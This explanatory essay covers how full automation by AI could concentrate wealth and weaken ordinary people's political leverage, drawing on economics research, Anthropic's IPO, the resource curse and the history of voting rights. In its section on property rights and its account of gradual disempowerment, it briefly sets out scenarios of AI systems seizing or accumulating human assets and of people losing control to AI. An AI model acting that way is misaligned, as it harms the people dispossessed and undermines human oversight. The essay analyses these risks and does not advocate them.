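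For the third premise, Trammell and Patel need only plentiful capital and, for each product, a machine-made alternative that buyers regard as a fairly close substitute. People might still work, even for high wages. But the premise would fail if buyers kept spending a large part of their income on services from other people, because labour would then remain scarce. Imas explores this scenario without predicting it.

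### Who owns the capital now

If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would resemble the distribution of wealth, which is much more unequal. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale from 0 to 1. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100 per cent would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

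People hold different mixes of assets, however. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Company shares would probably gain far more from automation, and their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households held, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent.

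### Two families over a century

Inequality keeps rising only if some people go on accumulating wealth faster than others, so a high starting level is not enough. Trammell and Patel accept that if everyone saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps an income Gini of 0.95.

For a family that lives entirely on its capital,

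growth of wealth = return on capital × share of income saved

Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 10 per cent a year on it. One saves half of its income, so its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The other saves 70 per cent, so its wealth grows by 7 per cent.

| Years | Wealth at 5% | Wealth at 7% | Faster family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
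| 50 | $11 million | $29 million | 72% |
| 100 | $132 million | $868 million | 87% |
| 200 | $17 billion | $753 billion | 98% |

If one family's wealth keeps growing more slowly than another's, the slower family still becomes very rich, but its share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero. Today, a falling return on capital would slow the growth of both families' wealth, and rising wages would help people with no capital start saving. Under full automation neither would happen, and a family with no capital and no wage would have nothing to invest.

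The spiral is slow, taking a century to make one fortune 6.6 times as large as another. Someone with $10 million is already 100 times as rich as someone with $100,000, so the starting distribution would matter more than the spiral for several generations. The spiral would be faster if automation raised returns. At a return of 30 per cent, the same saving habits would open that gap in 37 years.

Differences in returns could have the same effect as differences in saving. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, the people who took roughly the right amount of risk would eventually own almost everything, because overly cautious investors would fall behind and overly bold ones would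 eventually lose their wealth.

### Can ordinary savers buy into AI?

Trammell and Patel expect the gap in returns to persist partly because young firms grow fastest while they are private. Small investors cannot easily judge the value of secret technology, and a firm that published the details would lose some of that value. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. The essay gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Sultan of Oman could invest in it directly, but an American saving for retirement could not.

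That example is out of date. xAI became part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed in November with the largest initial public offering in history. Anthropic (2026) reported that it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies.

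Ordinary savers could take part in Anthropic's IPO. *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (Choe, 2026) reports that the company expected up to 20 per cent of the offering to go to individual investors, compared with the 5 to 10 per cent that most offerings reserve. If the stock joins the Nasdaq 100 index, funds that track the index will buy it automatically, and many more people will own it without choosing it. The S&P 500, which more funds follow, requires at least twelve months of trading first.

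But the public bought in after much of the growth had happened. The offering implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so the shares on sale were only about 6 per cent of the company. A tenfold gain from there would require a valuation of $15 trillion. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two venture capital firms each held about $25 billion of stock at the offer price, and that Menlo was set to make more than ten times its money. Amazon did better still on some of its investment. It had lent Anthropic money that it could convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $83, those shares were worth about 40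 or 16 times as much.

Amazon's gain also reached ordinary savers, since anyone with an American index fund owned a little of Amazon and Google, and through them a little of Anthropic. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this indirect ownership but consider it only a partial remedy.

Buying shares in Anthropic did not give the public control of the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and a trust whose members appoint their own successors elects the other four (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). An outside shareholder therefore receives the same profit per share as anyone else but cannot outvote the founders on a sale of the company. Under this arrangement, income from AI can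 spread to millions of shareholders while control stays concentrated in a handful of people.

Trammell, who co-wrote the essay, has become less worried about access to investments. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said that investing in the whole economy is "already not that hard" and correctly predicted that AI developers would start going public. Patel was less sure, because a few private companies might still collect most of the gains. OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December.

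How much this matters depends on who profits from AI. In the same interview, Imas contrasted electricity, whose benefits went largely to the people and firms that used it, with social media, whose profits went to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, a fund that owns a little of every company will capture most of the gains, and missing Anthropic's early funding rounds will matter little. A public listing still helps only people with money to invest, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

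### What breaks up a fortune

The descendants of nineteenth-century tycoons do not own most of America. Patel suggests they might be trillionaires if their families could have invested in the whole economy, but index funds did not exist. Many heirs also spent their money, invested it badly or gave it away, and new entrepreneurs overtook old families. Trammell and Patel expect this last source of turnover to disappear once AI systems start the new companies and existing owners own the AI systems.

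Dividing estates among heirs reduces fortunes only when rich people have more than two children or marry someone poorer. Two equally rich people who marry and have two children can leave each child as much as either parent had. If the faster-growing family's $868 million went to ten heirs after a century, however, each would have $87 million, less than a sole heir to the slower family's $132 million. In *Dos Capital*, a long critique of the essay, the blogger Zvi expects an AI advanced enough for this scenario to cure ageing, which might leave few estates to divide.

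Giving could do more to disperse wealth. Imas points out that tycoons have often wanted admiration and built libraries to get it, and that most people eventually have enough. Trammell replies that a few exceptions would be enough to concentrate wealth, because the people who are never satisfied save the most and so end up with most of it. Donating to a foundation may not disperse a fortune. American foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, so one that earned 30 per cent would still grow quickly. Trusts can already stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly, and a family could appoint an AI trustee that nobody could persuade to release the money sooner.

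The fourth premise therefore looks plausible if fortunes depend only on what their owners do with them. But governments could intervene, and Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest. Poor countries have many workers with little equipment, so a new machine can add more to output there than in a country where everyone already has one. Investors build garment factories where wages are low, and local workers gain jobs, equipment and know-how.

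A fully automated factory does not need workers, so it would produce no more in Bangladesh than in Texas. Trammell and Patel, following earlier work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. If a country with $200,000 of capital per person and another with $10,000 grow at the same rate, the first will remain 20 times as rich, and the poorer country will no longer catch up as it grows.

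Natural resources could help a few countries, as oil has helped the Gulf states attract data centres. But only about 5 per cent of the world's income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Poor countries might escape this result by buying foreign assets before full automation arrives. In Patel's interview, Trammell recommends that they start now, through state investment funds or by helping citizens to buy shares. If returns became very high, modest savings could pay for a lot of consumption. But the countries with the most to lose have the least to invest. Imas suggests that AI models anyone can download might also help, by letting poor countries skip stages of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking. Free models would raise living standards, but they would not restore the advantage of cheap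 labour, and somebody would still have to own the computers that run them.

### Does the capital share have to reach 100 per cent?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise if machines can replace workers more easily, but argues that it need not approach 100 per cent. It would do so only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task or accumulated faster than labour for ever.

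Capital can accumulate endlessly only if it keeps earning enough to cover its depreciation and reward savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, new capital must earn at least 33 per cent a year, however much already exists. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

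The required 33 per cent return may be easier to reach than it sounds. A $100,000 robot that did the work of a $50,000-a-year employee would earn 50 per cent a year before running costs. The better or cheaper machines that make old ones obsolete also earn more per dollar invested. Albrecht's stronger argument is that land or another scarce input could eventually lower the return. Trammell and Patel themselves expect natural resources to become the main source of income if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the world. Income could still be very concentrated, but it would go to landowners.

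Inequality could be extreme even if capital's share of income were 70 per cent rather than 100. If everyone earned the same wage and a tiny group owned all the capital, the income Gini would equal the capital share, so a 70 per cent share would mean a Gini of 0.7, higher than any country has recorded. Wealth could also keep concentrating after the total stock of capital stopped growing, because patient families could go on buying assets from impatient ones. Albrecht's objection therefore implies a floor under workers' income, but wealth would still tend to concentrate.

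Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers on the way to full automation. Suppose savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax. If the government takes half of all income from capital, investments must earn 8 per cent before tax, and savers stop financing those that earn less. Workers then have less equipment and lower wages, while savers still get 4 per cent. A global tax would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

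Zvi replies that the government could send the revenue to workers. In Albrecht's example, this would at best give workers back what they lost in wages, because owners bear none of the tax in the long run. That result depends on the extreme assumption that savers refuse to accept any lower return. It also stops applying under full automation with perfect substitutes, where wages no longer depend on the amount of capital (see the last row of the first table). A capital tax would then slow growth, which Trammell and Patel accept, but would not cut wages.

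### Would property rights survive?

All of this assumes that today's owners would keep what they own. Zvi lists several unstated premises of the essay, including that people still hold most of the capital, that they keep control of their investments, and that others respect property claims of unlimited size. He quotes Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain subject to human control and 2025 property laws.

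People could lose their property in several ways, with different effects on inequality. Voters might confiscate the largest fortunes, which would reduce inequality among people. AI systems might seize assets by force, which would leave everyone poor. Or they might acquire them legally, if the law let them own property and they invested better than people did. A reader commenting on the essay argues that this last outcome is the likely one, because rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital and AI systems would identify the ones worth buying before people did. The human share of wealth could then fall to almost nothing.

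Giving AI systems property might make human property safer. On the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems would then want property to be secure, and that taking people's assets could disrupt the capital markets these systems relied on. This would hold even if the systems had no use for human labour. Zvi doubts it, because powerful groups have often taken property from weaker ones while respecting it among themselves. Colonial history supports his doubt, since European settlers had reliable property law for one another while taking land from people outside it.

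Trammell and Patel describe what would follow if Piketty's model were correct and AI brought about an economy that grows through capital alone. That model assumes owners can keep the capital they accumulate, so the objection does not refute the argument. But it does weaken the essay's advice to people who want a large share of future wealth, which is to start accumulating capital as early as possible. A person who expects property rights to collapse has much less reason to follow that advice.

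### Would it matter if everyone were rich?

Zvi questions whether extreme inequality would be a problem. He would happily live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and did not age. According to Zvi, Patel thinks such a gap would be hard to justify even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year.

Under full automation, people with no capital would depend on transfers, although these could be cheap. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 workers and an output of $1 billion, a tax of 1 per cent of output would give each worker $100,000 a year, twice their wage. Zvi accepts the need for such transfers, and calls them charity if the recipients have no way to insist on them.

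Goods that machines cannot make more of would also become more expensive. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach. Everyone else could have excellent medical care but be unable to afford a home by the sea. That would be a loss, but few people would give up the medical care to avoid it.

Influence over government is scarce in the same way, and losing it would harm people more than losing a beach. Zvi considers this the good argument against extreme inequality. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not try to tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up news media, but now says that some have done all three. A transfer of $100,000 a year would be secure only while the people paying for it were unable or unwilling to vote it away.

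## Would people lose political power if their work were no longer needed?

People who lived on government payments would need some way to make governments keep paying. Ordinary people can put pressure on employers and governments today partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Full automation would end most of that need. Whether people would then lose their political power depends on how much of it comes from being needed. The history of voting rights and of oil-rich states offers some evidence.

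### Where the leverage comes from

A strike hurts an employer because output stops. In the earlier example of an automated economy with 100 workers and an output of $1 billion, a strike by all of them would cut output by 0.5 per cent. People would also lose the leverage they get from threatening to emigrate. A government has a reason to keep a doctor content because she would take her skills and taxes with her if she left, whereas it would save money if someone who lives on transfers left.

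*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments also rely on most people willingly paying their taxes and obeying the law. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator whose soldiers and officials were loyal machines would no longer need human supporters.

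People could still vote if their work were no longer needed. But an election matters only if the losers leave office and officials carry out the winners' decisions. If machines that obey the incumbent did the work of officials and soldiers, nobody could refuse an order to ignore the result. Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that democracy's balance of power depends on the "average person having leverage through creating economic value", a remark Butterick quotes in *Extinction-level capitalism*.

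### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares income from AI to income from oil. Many countries rich in oil or minerals have grown slowly and been badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute it to rulers' incentives. A government that relies on taxes from a varied economy collects more when people are educated, healthy and free to start companies, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools and courts. But if its money comes from oil, it needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil out.

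AI could put every government and large company in the position of an oil state, with little need for most people's work. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that nobody powerful would profit from funding schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need some people to run the industry and guard the ruler, and their oil will eventually run out, which gives them a reason to develop other businesses.

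### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also cannot run without people, which limits how badly they can treat us. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

All three could drift away from what people want without any AI system trying to seize power:

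- **The economy:** Firms that let AI make decisions beat firms that wait for a person to approve them. Consumers now account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States. As wages disappear, companies may produce more for other buyers, including AI systems.
- **Culture:** Harmful ideologies have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them. If AI systems create and spread ideas, an ideology could thrive while its human followers suffered.
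- **The state:** AI advises ministers, drafts laws and predicts protests before they start. Elections continue but decide less and less.

Drift in one area can speed up drift in another. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people come to rely on it just as it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might still live well under such a system but have little say in it. In their worst case, competing uses drive up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

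The two accounts disagree about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect human owners and officials to keep control, at least for a while, and to neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think that even presidents and chief executives could lose control, because anyone who refuses to hand decisions to AI loses ground to a rival who does. Distributing income and power better among people would largely solve the neglect that Drago and Laine describe, but it would not stop people from losing control to AI.

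Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the first outcome much more plausible. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital. He also argues that only a few dozen people lead the top states and AI companies, which is few enough to strike a deal, and that they will hear about the danger in time if their AI systems are honest. He guesses that either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its users want is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though AI does what its users want. He describes his notes as very rough.

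Davidson's argument is persuasive if two or three developers dominate. It is weaker in a case he himself describes, where there are about 20 leading developers in several rival blocs and the public comes to think AI systems should be free to pursue their own aims. People could also choose to put their wealth outside human control. If a founder left a company to an AI-run foundation with instructions to reinvest all profits forever, no living person would receive or direct the money.

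Both accounts depend on AI continuing to advance while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption that gradual scenarios share. If millions of people in a country were losing their income, unrest might slow AI development, although competing governments would have reasons to continue it.

### What oil has done to democracy

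The comparison with oil can be tested against a large body of research. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil makes dictatorships last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A review that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a nontrivial harmful effect on democracy.

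The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers lower taxes and buy off opponents. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that tested part of this. Villagers assigned to a "taxation" treatment monitored officials more closely than those assigned to a "windfall" treatment. This supports the idea that people who pay for a government watch it more carefully, but it cannot show what happens when the government does not need them.

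Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the link between oil and dictatorship. Oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways unrelated to oil, and comparing countries can make those differences look like an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, and found no sign that rising oil income made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the data reach back to 1800, whereas oil began to protect dictators only after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies. Allowing for a change after 1980 reverses the result. States with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies from 1960 to 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. This account comes from a review by Ross, who took part in the dispute, but other researchers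 have also found a change around 1980.

If Ross is right about the timing, it matters whether AI profits go directly to the government. They now go mostly to private companies, as much oil income did in the 1960s. If a government taxed those companies, it would still not need its citizens' work, but it would need the companies, which might become the voters' main rivals for influence. If it took them over, it would be in the position of a modern oil state.

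The evidence is less clear for countries that are already democracies. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it makes poor democracies with weak institutions more likely to break down but stabilises rich ones with strong institutions. The evidence therefore gives stronger support to the prediction that AI income would help existing dictators than to the prediction that it would end democracy in a country like Germany.

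Oil income also doesn't determine how a dictator treats people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 a year per person and kept one ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine accept this, but expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove that fear.

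### Why Norway did well

Norway began producing oil in 1973 and became one of the richest countries in the world. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, attribute this largely to the country's long democratic tradition, efficient civil service and strong labour movement, all of which predated the oil. Many groups could therefore block an attempt by a few people to take the money. Most voters also had more to gain from public services than from tax cuts, and the government spent accordingly. More generally, Mehlum and colleagues find that natural resources slow growth in countries with poor institutions and raise it in countries with good ones.

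Norway is therefore the best evidence that a democracy can receive a huge income from something other than its people's work and stay democratic. But Norway never stopped needing its workers, so its experience cannot show whether democratic institutions would survive if the work that helped to build them disappeared. The share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65 per cent in 1970 to 80 per cent in 2006, as public childcare and education helped many more women to take jobs. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 per cent, so most of the rest still came from an economy that people ran. The labour movement that helped to secure a fair division of the oil money had developed in factories.

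### Why elites shared the vote

Voting rights raise a similar question, because in most countries a small elite once had the power to refuse them. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites didn't simply hand out money instead because poor people would not have believed a promise to keep paying once the danger of revolt had passed. The vote made the promise believable because it let poor people set the taxes themselves.

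In their model, the most that an elite can offer while keeping power is worth, per year,

own income + transfer × (1 − β × (1 − q))

where q is the chance that poor people are able to revolt in any given year, and β is how much they value next year's income relative to this year's. Suppose that a poor person earns 100, that democracy would add a transfer of 50, and that a revolution would be worth 130 a year. With β at 0.95 and a 10 per cent chance of being able to revolt, the elite's promise is worth only about 107. Poor people will revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 150. If the chance is 90 per cent, the promise is worth about 145 and the elite can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain why Germany, with the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

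If automated police made revolt hopeless, the elite in this model would offer neither votes nor money. But the model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted, so people who already had it when automation arrived would keep it and go on taxing the rich. The model therefore supports a gloomy forecast for today's dictatorships and, if voting rights really are permanent, a hopeful one for democracies.

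Historians and political scientists give other reasons for the spread of the vote. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews evidence that rulers gave people political rights in return for military service and wartime taxes, and that industrial economies needed educated workers. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, mostly because heavily armed populations are no more likely to live in democracies. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the ability to revolt, and *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, from Democratic Audit, recounts how the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany came before reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Machines that could fight, work and police would weaken all of these reasons for sharing power, so it matters little for a forecast about automation which explanation is right.

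### Pensioners and children

The most familiar evidence that people don't have to be economically useful to be treated well is that pensioners and young children have legal rights and receive a great deal of public money, though they do little or no paid work.

But pensioners and children have allies who work. Workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Children have parents who vote, and the children will one day work and pay taxes. After full automation, those allies would have no more economic leverage than the pensioners. The comparison holds only if votes would protect people even when no voter could back them up with a strike.

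The low cost of transfers in such a rich economy would not alone guarantee that an elite paid them, though it might do so out of kindness or to avoid trouble. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could also have afforded to save many more children's lives, but did not.

### Taxing capital while voters can

Voters who see their bargaining power shrinking could use it before it is gone. Davidson points out that people could set a tax of more than 50 per cent on any income AI systems earned, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Position* calls for taxes on AI to be in place before governments lose their reason to pass them.

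*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that public deficits grow when labour's share of income falls, because governments currently tax labour more heavily than capital. Suppose total income is 100, of which labour receives 60 and pays 30 per cent in tax, while capital receives 40 and pays 15 per cent. Revenue is 24. If labour's share falls to 45 per cent, revenue falls to 21.75, and the economy has to grow by about 10 per cent to make up the difference. Public services also become more expensive in the paper's main model, because they rely heavily on labour and automation raises wages.

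A capital tax would solve this only if the government could collect it and keep it in place. Data centres are hard to hide, but a company can build its next one abroad, and taxing the profits may require several countries to agree. A law passed in 2030 also does not guarantee that anyone will still pay the tax in 2060, which is the problem poor people faced in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Publicly owned shares might be harder to take away than a yearly transfer, but a government could sell or seize those too.

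The rich would also have more reason to resist democracy. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, expects automation to increase demands for radical redistribution, which would make democracy more costly to the people who own the machines. Early taxation would protect people after full automation only if the owners found it easier to keep paying than to overturn the system that taxes them.

### Rights that outlive their causes

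Laws and customs often last longer than the circumstances that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably contributed to democratisation, especially to votes for women, so not every right began as a concession to people who could threaten the elite. They also argue that once people have the vote and have formed parties, it is hard to exclude them again.

Rulers have still taken away political rights while they needed people as workers and soldiers, so being needed has never guaranteed those rights. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the next year. In a later paper, *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson note that many Latin American coups aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in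 2023, and a study that found only a fifth of democracies avoid collapse once that process begins.

Customs survive partly because people who believe in them hold important posts. A judge can rule against a president, and a general can refuse to arrest the judge. Rights would outlast full automation only if people kept enough of these posts, or if the machines that replaced them refused unlawful orders from anyone. Davidson suggests that everyone could also have an AI system that represents their political interests, which would help people understand laws and decisions too complicated to check unaided. Whether AI systems obey the law, the citizen or the person in office depends on how companies and governments build them, and these builders have an interest in the outcome.

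## Should governments prepare before the disruption is visible?

If people need to secure a share of AI's gains while they still have bargaining power, they have to act before AI has harmed most of them. It is hard to persuade a finance minister of this, because total employment shows no effect from AI yet and governments have plenty of problems that do appear in the statistics. Whether it makes sense to wait depends on how much the statistics could show at this stage, and on whether preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early.

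### Two readings of quiet data

Korinek and colleagues give two explanations for the small effects so far. AI may have only modest economic effects, in which case existing institutions need little adjustment. Or the economy may be at the very beginning of a much larger change, in which case the ways people receive an income may have to change too.

Both explanations fit the data, partly because people still use AI for only a small part of their work. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. These workers said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, employment would be only about 2 per cent lower than without AI.

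Existing studies might not detect a loss of that size. Meng and Chen calculate that if employers turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts, an occupation's employment would fall by about 0.36 per cent for each 1 per cent of its working time spent with AI. When they repeat a well-known comparison of more and less exposed occupations, the margin of error extends to 0.39 per cent. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that employers turned all of the saved time into job cuts, or none of it. The figures depend on debatable assumptions, including that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure score, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results.

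A large shock would be easier to see. *Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic report by Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), compares unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among those with no exposure. The comparison could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. In what the report calls a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment in the exposed group would rise from 3 to 6 per cent. Massenkoff and McCrory have seen no increase close to that size.

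Employment also lags behind what AI can do. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that a language model could speed up 94 per cent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but that people used Claude for only 33 per cent of them. A law firm that buys a capable contract-reviewing program still has to check its reliability, connect it to old record systems and settle who is liable for its mistakes. The firm might then stop replacing lawyers who leave, and employment would fall only after that. Tawil points out that factory owners took more than forty years to redesign their buildings around electric motors.

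Slow adoption can reduce the damage as well as delay it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, simulate an economy in which AI makes existing firms more efficient and new products more worthwhile to develop. Paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent if the efficiency gain arrives all at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, they fall by only a quarter of a per cent and recover after about seven years. Up to early 2026, industries more exposed to AI showed no unusual pattern of job creation or job loss. The model predicts this, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

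Early data can even exaggerate the harm, because payroll statistics record cuts at existing firms promptly and jobs at new firms late. By 1998, 42 per cent of American workers on payrolls worked for firms that had hired their first employee in 1978 or later. Someone who judged the computer's effect on jobs by looking at established firms in the early 1980s would have missed most of those jobs.

### What would tell the two readings apart?

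Governments should be able to tell which path the economy is on sooner from the amount of work people do with AI than from unemployment. AI's share of the economy's work was about 1.4 per cent in mid-2026. To reach the levels in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios by the start of 2030, it would have to grow by about 35 per cent a year in the modest scenario, 85 per cent in the substantial one and 140 per cent in the extreme one. If it grew steadily at those rates, it would be about 2.5, 5 or 8 per cent by mid-2028.

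Governments do not yet collect the figures they would need to make this comparison. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but Tawil notes that a yes-or-no answer does not show how much they use it or for what. He recommends that the Department of Labor consider obtaining better data from AI developers and payroll companies. He also suggests that researchers decide in advance which readings should trigger stronger measures.

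Broader economic signs would be more conclusive but would probably come later. The economist William Nordhaus devised several tests for an "economic singularity", a point after which AI makes growth accelerate sharply. His 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, concluded that this point was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes some of his tests among its twelve indicators. In July 2026 it rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence.

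The two indicators labeled strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker evidence than the label suggests. Both were rising long before ChatGPT, and the lab compares current values with 2010 levels, so the continuation of an old trend can count as strong evidence. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to jump in a transformation, had stayed within its usual range.

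Some economists see earlier signs in particular industries. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics concluded in February that AI was contributing a great deal to productivity, because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment fell. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and could go bankrupt unless their profits grow to match. This spending suggests that the firms expect large gains from AI, but they could be wrong.

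Economists may not agree that disruption has arrived even when it has. They still dispute how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports destroyed, decades after both began to spread, and they already disagree about AI. The fall in employment among junior software developers is one of the best-known signs of disruption, but Scherer (2026) objects in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* that it began before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues found the same for AI-exposed occupations more generally. A government that waits for a consensus could wait through most of the disruption.

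### How good have the forecasts been?

Forecasts of job losses have a poor record. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Total employment has grown since. They were estimating which jobs machines might become able to do, not how many people would lose them, but many people remember the estimate as a forecast of job losses.

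Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Demand for radiologists has since grown. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and Tawil adds that medical AI systems often do well in tests but fall short in real hospitals.

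Predictions about moving jobs abroad went wrong in a similar way. Massenkoff and McCrory describe a prominent study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

It is too early to judge Dario Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs. Karger and colleagues report that he also suggested unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, only the extreme one produces unemployment that high by 2030.

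Forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too cautious than too optimistic. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of predictions with what happened and finds that the general public and forecasters with excellent records underestimated progress most. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

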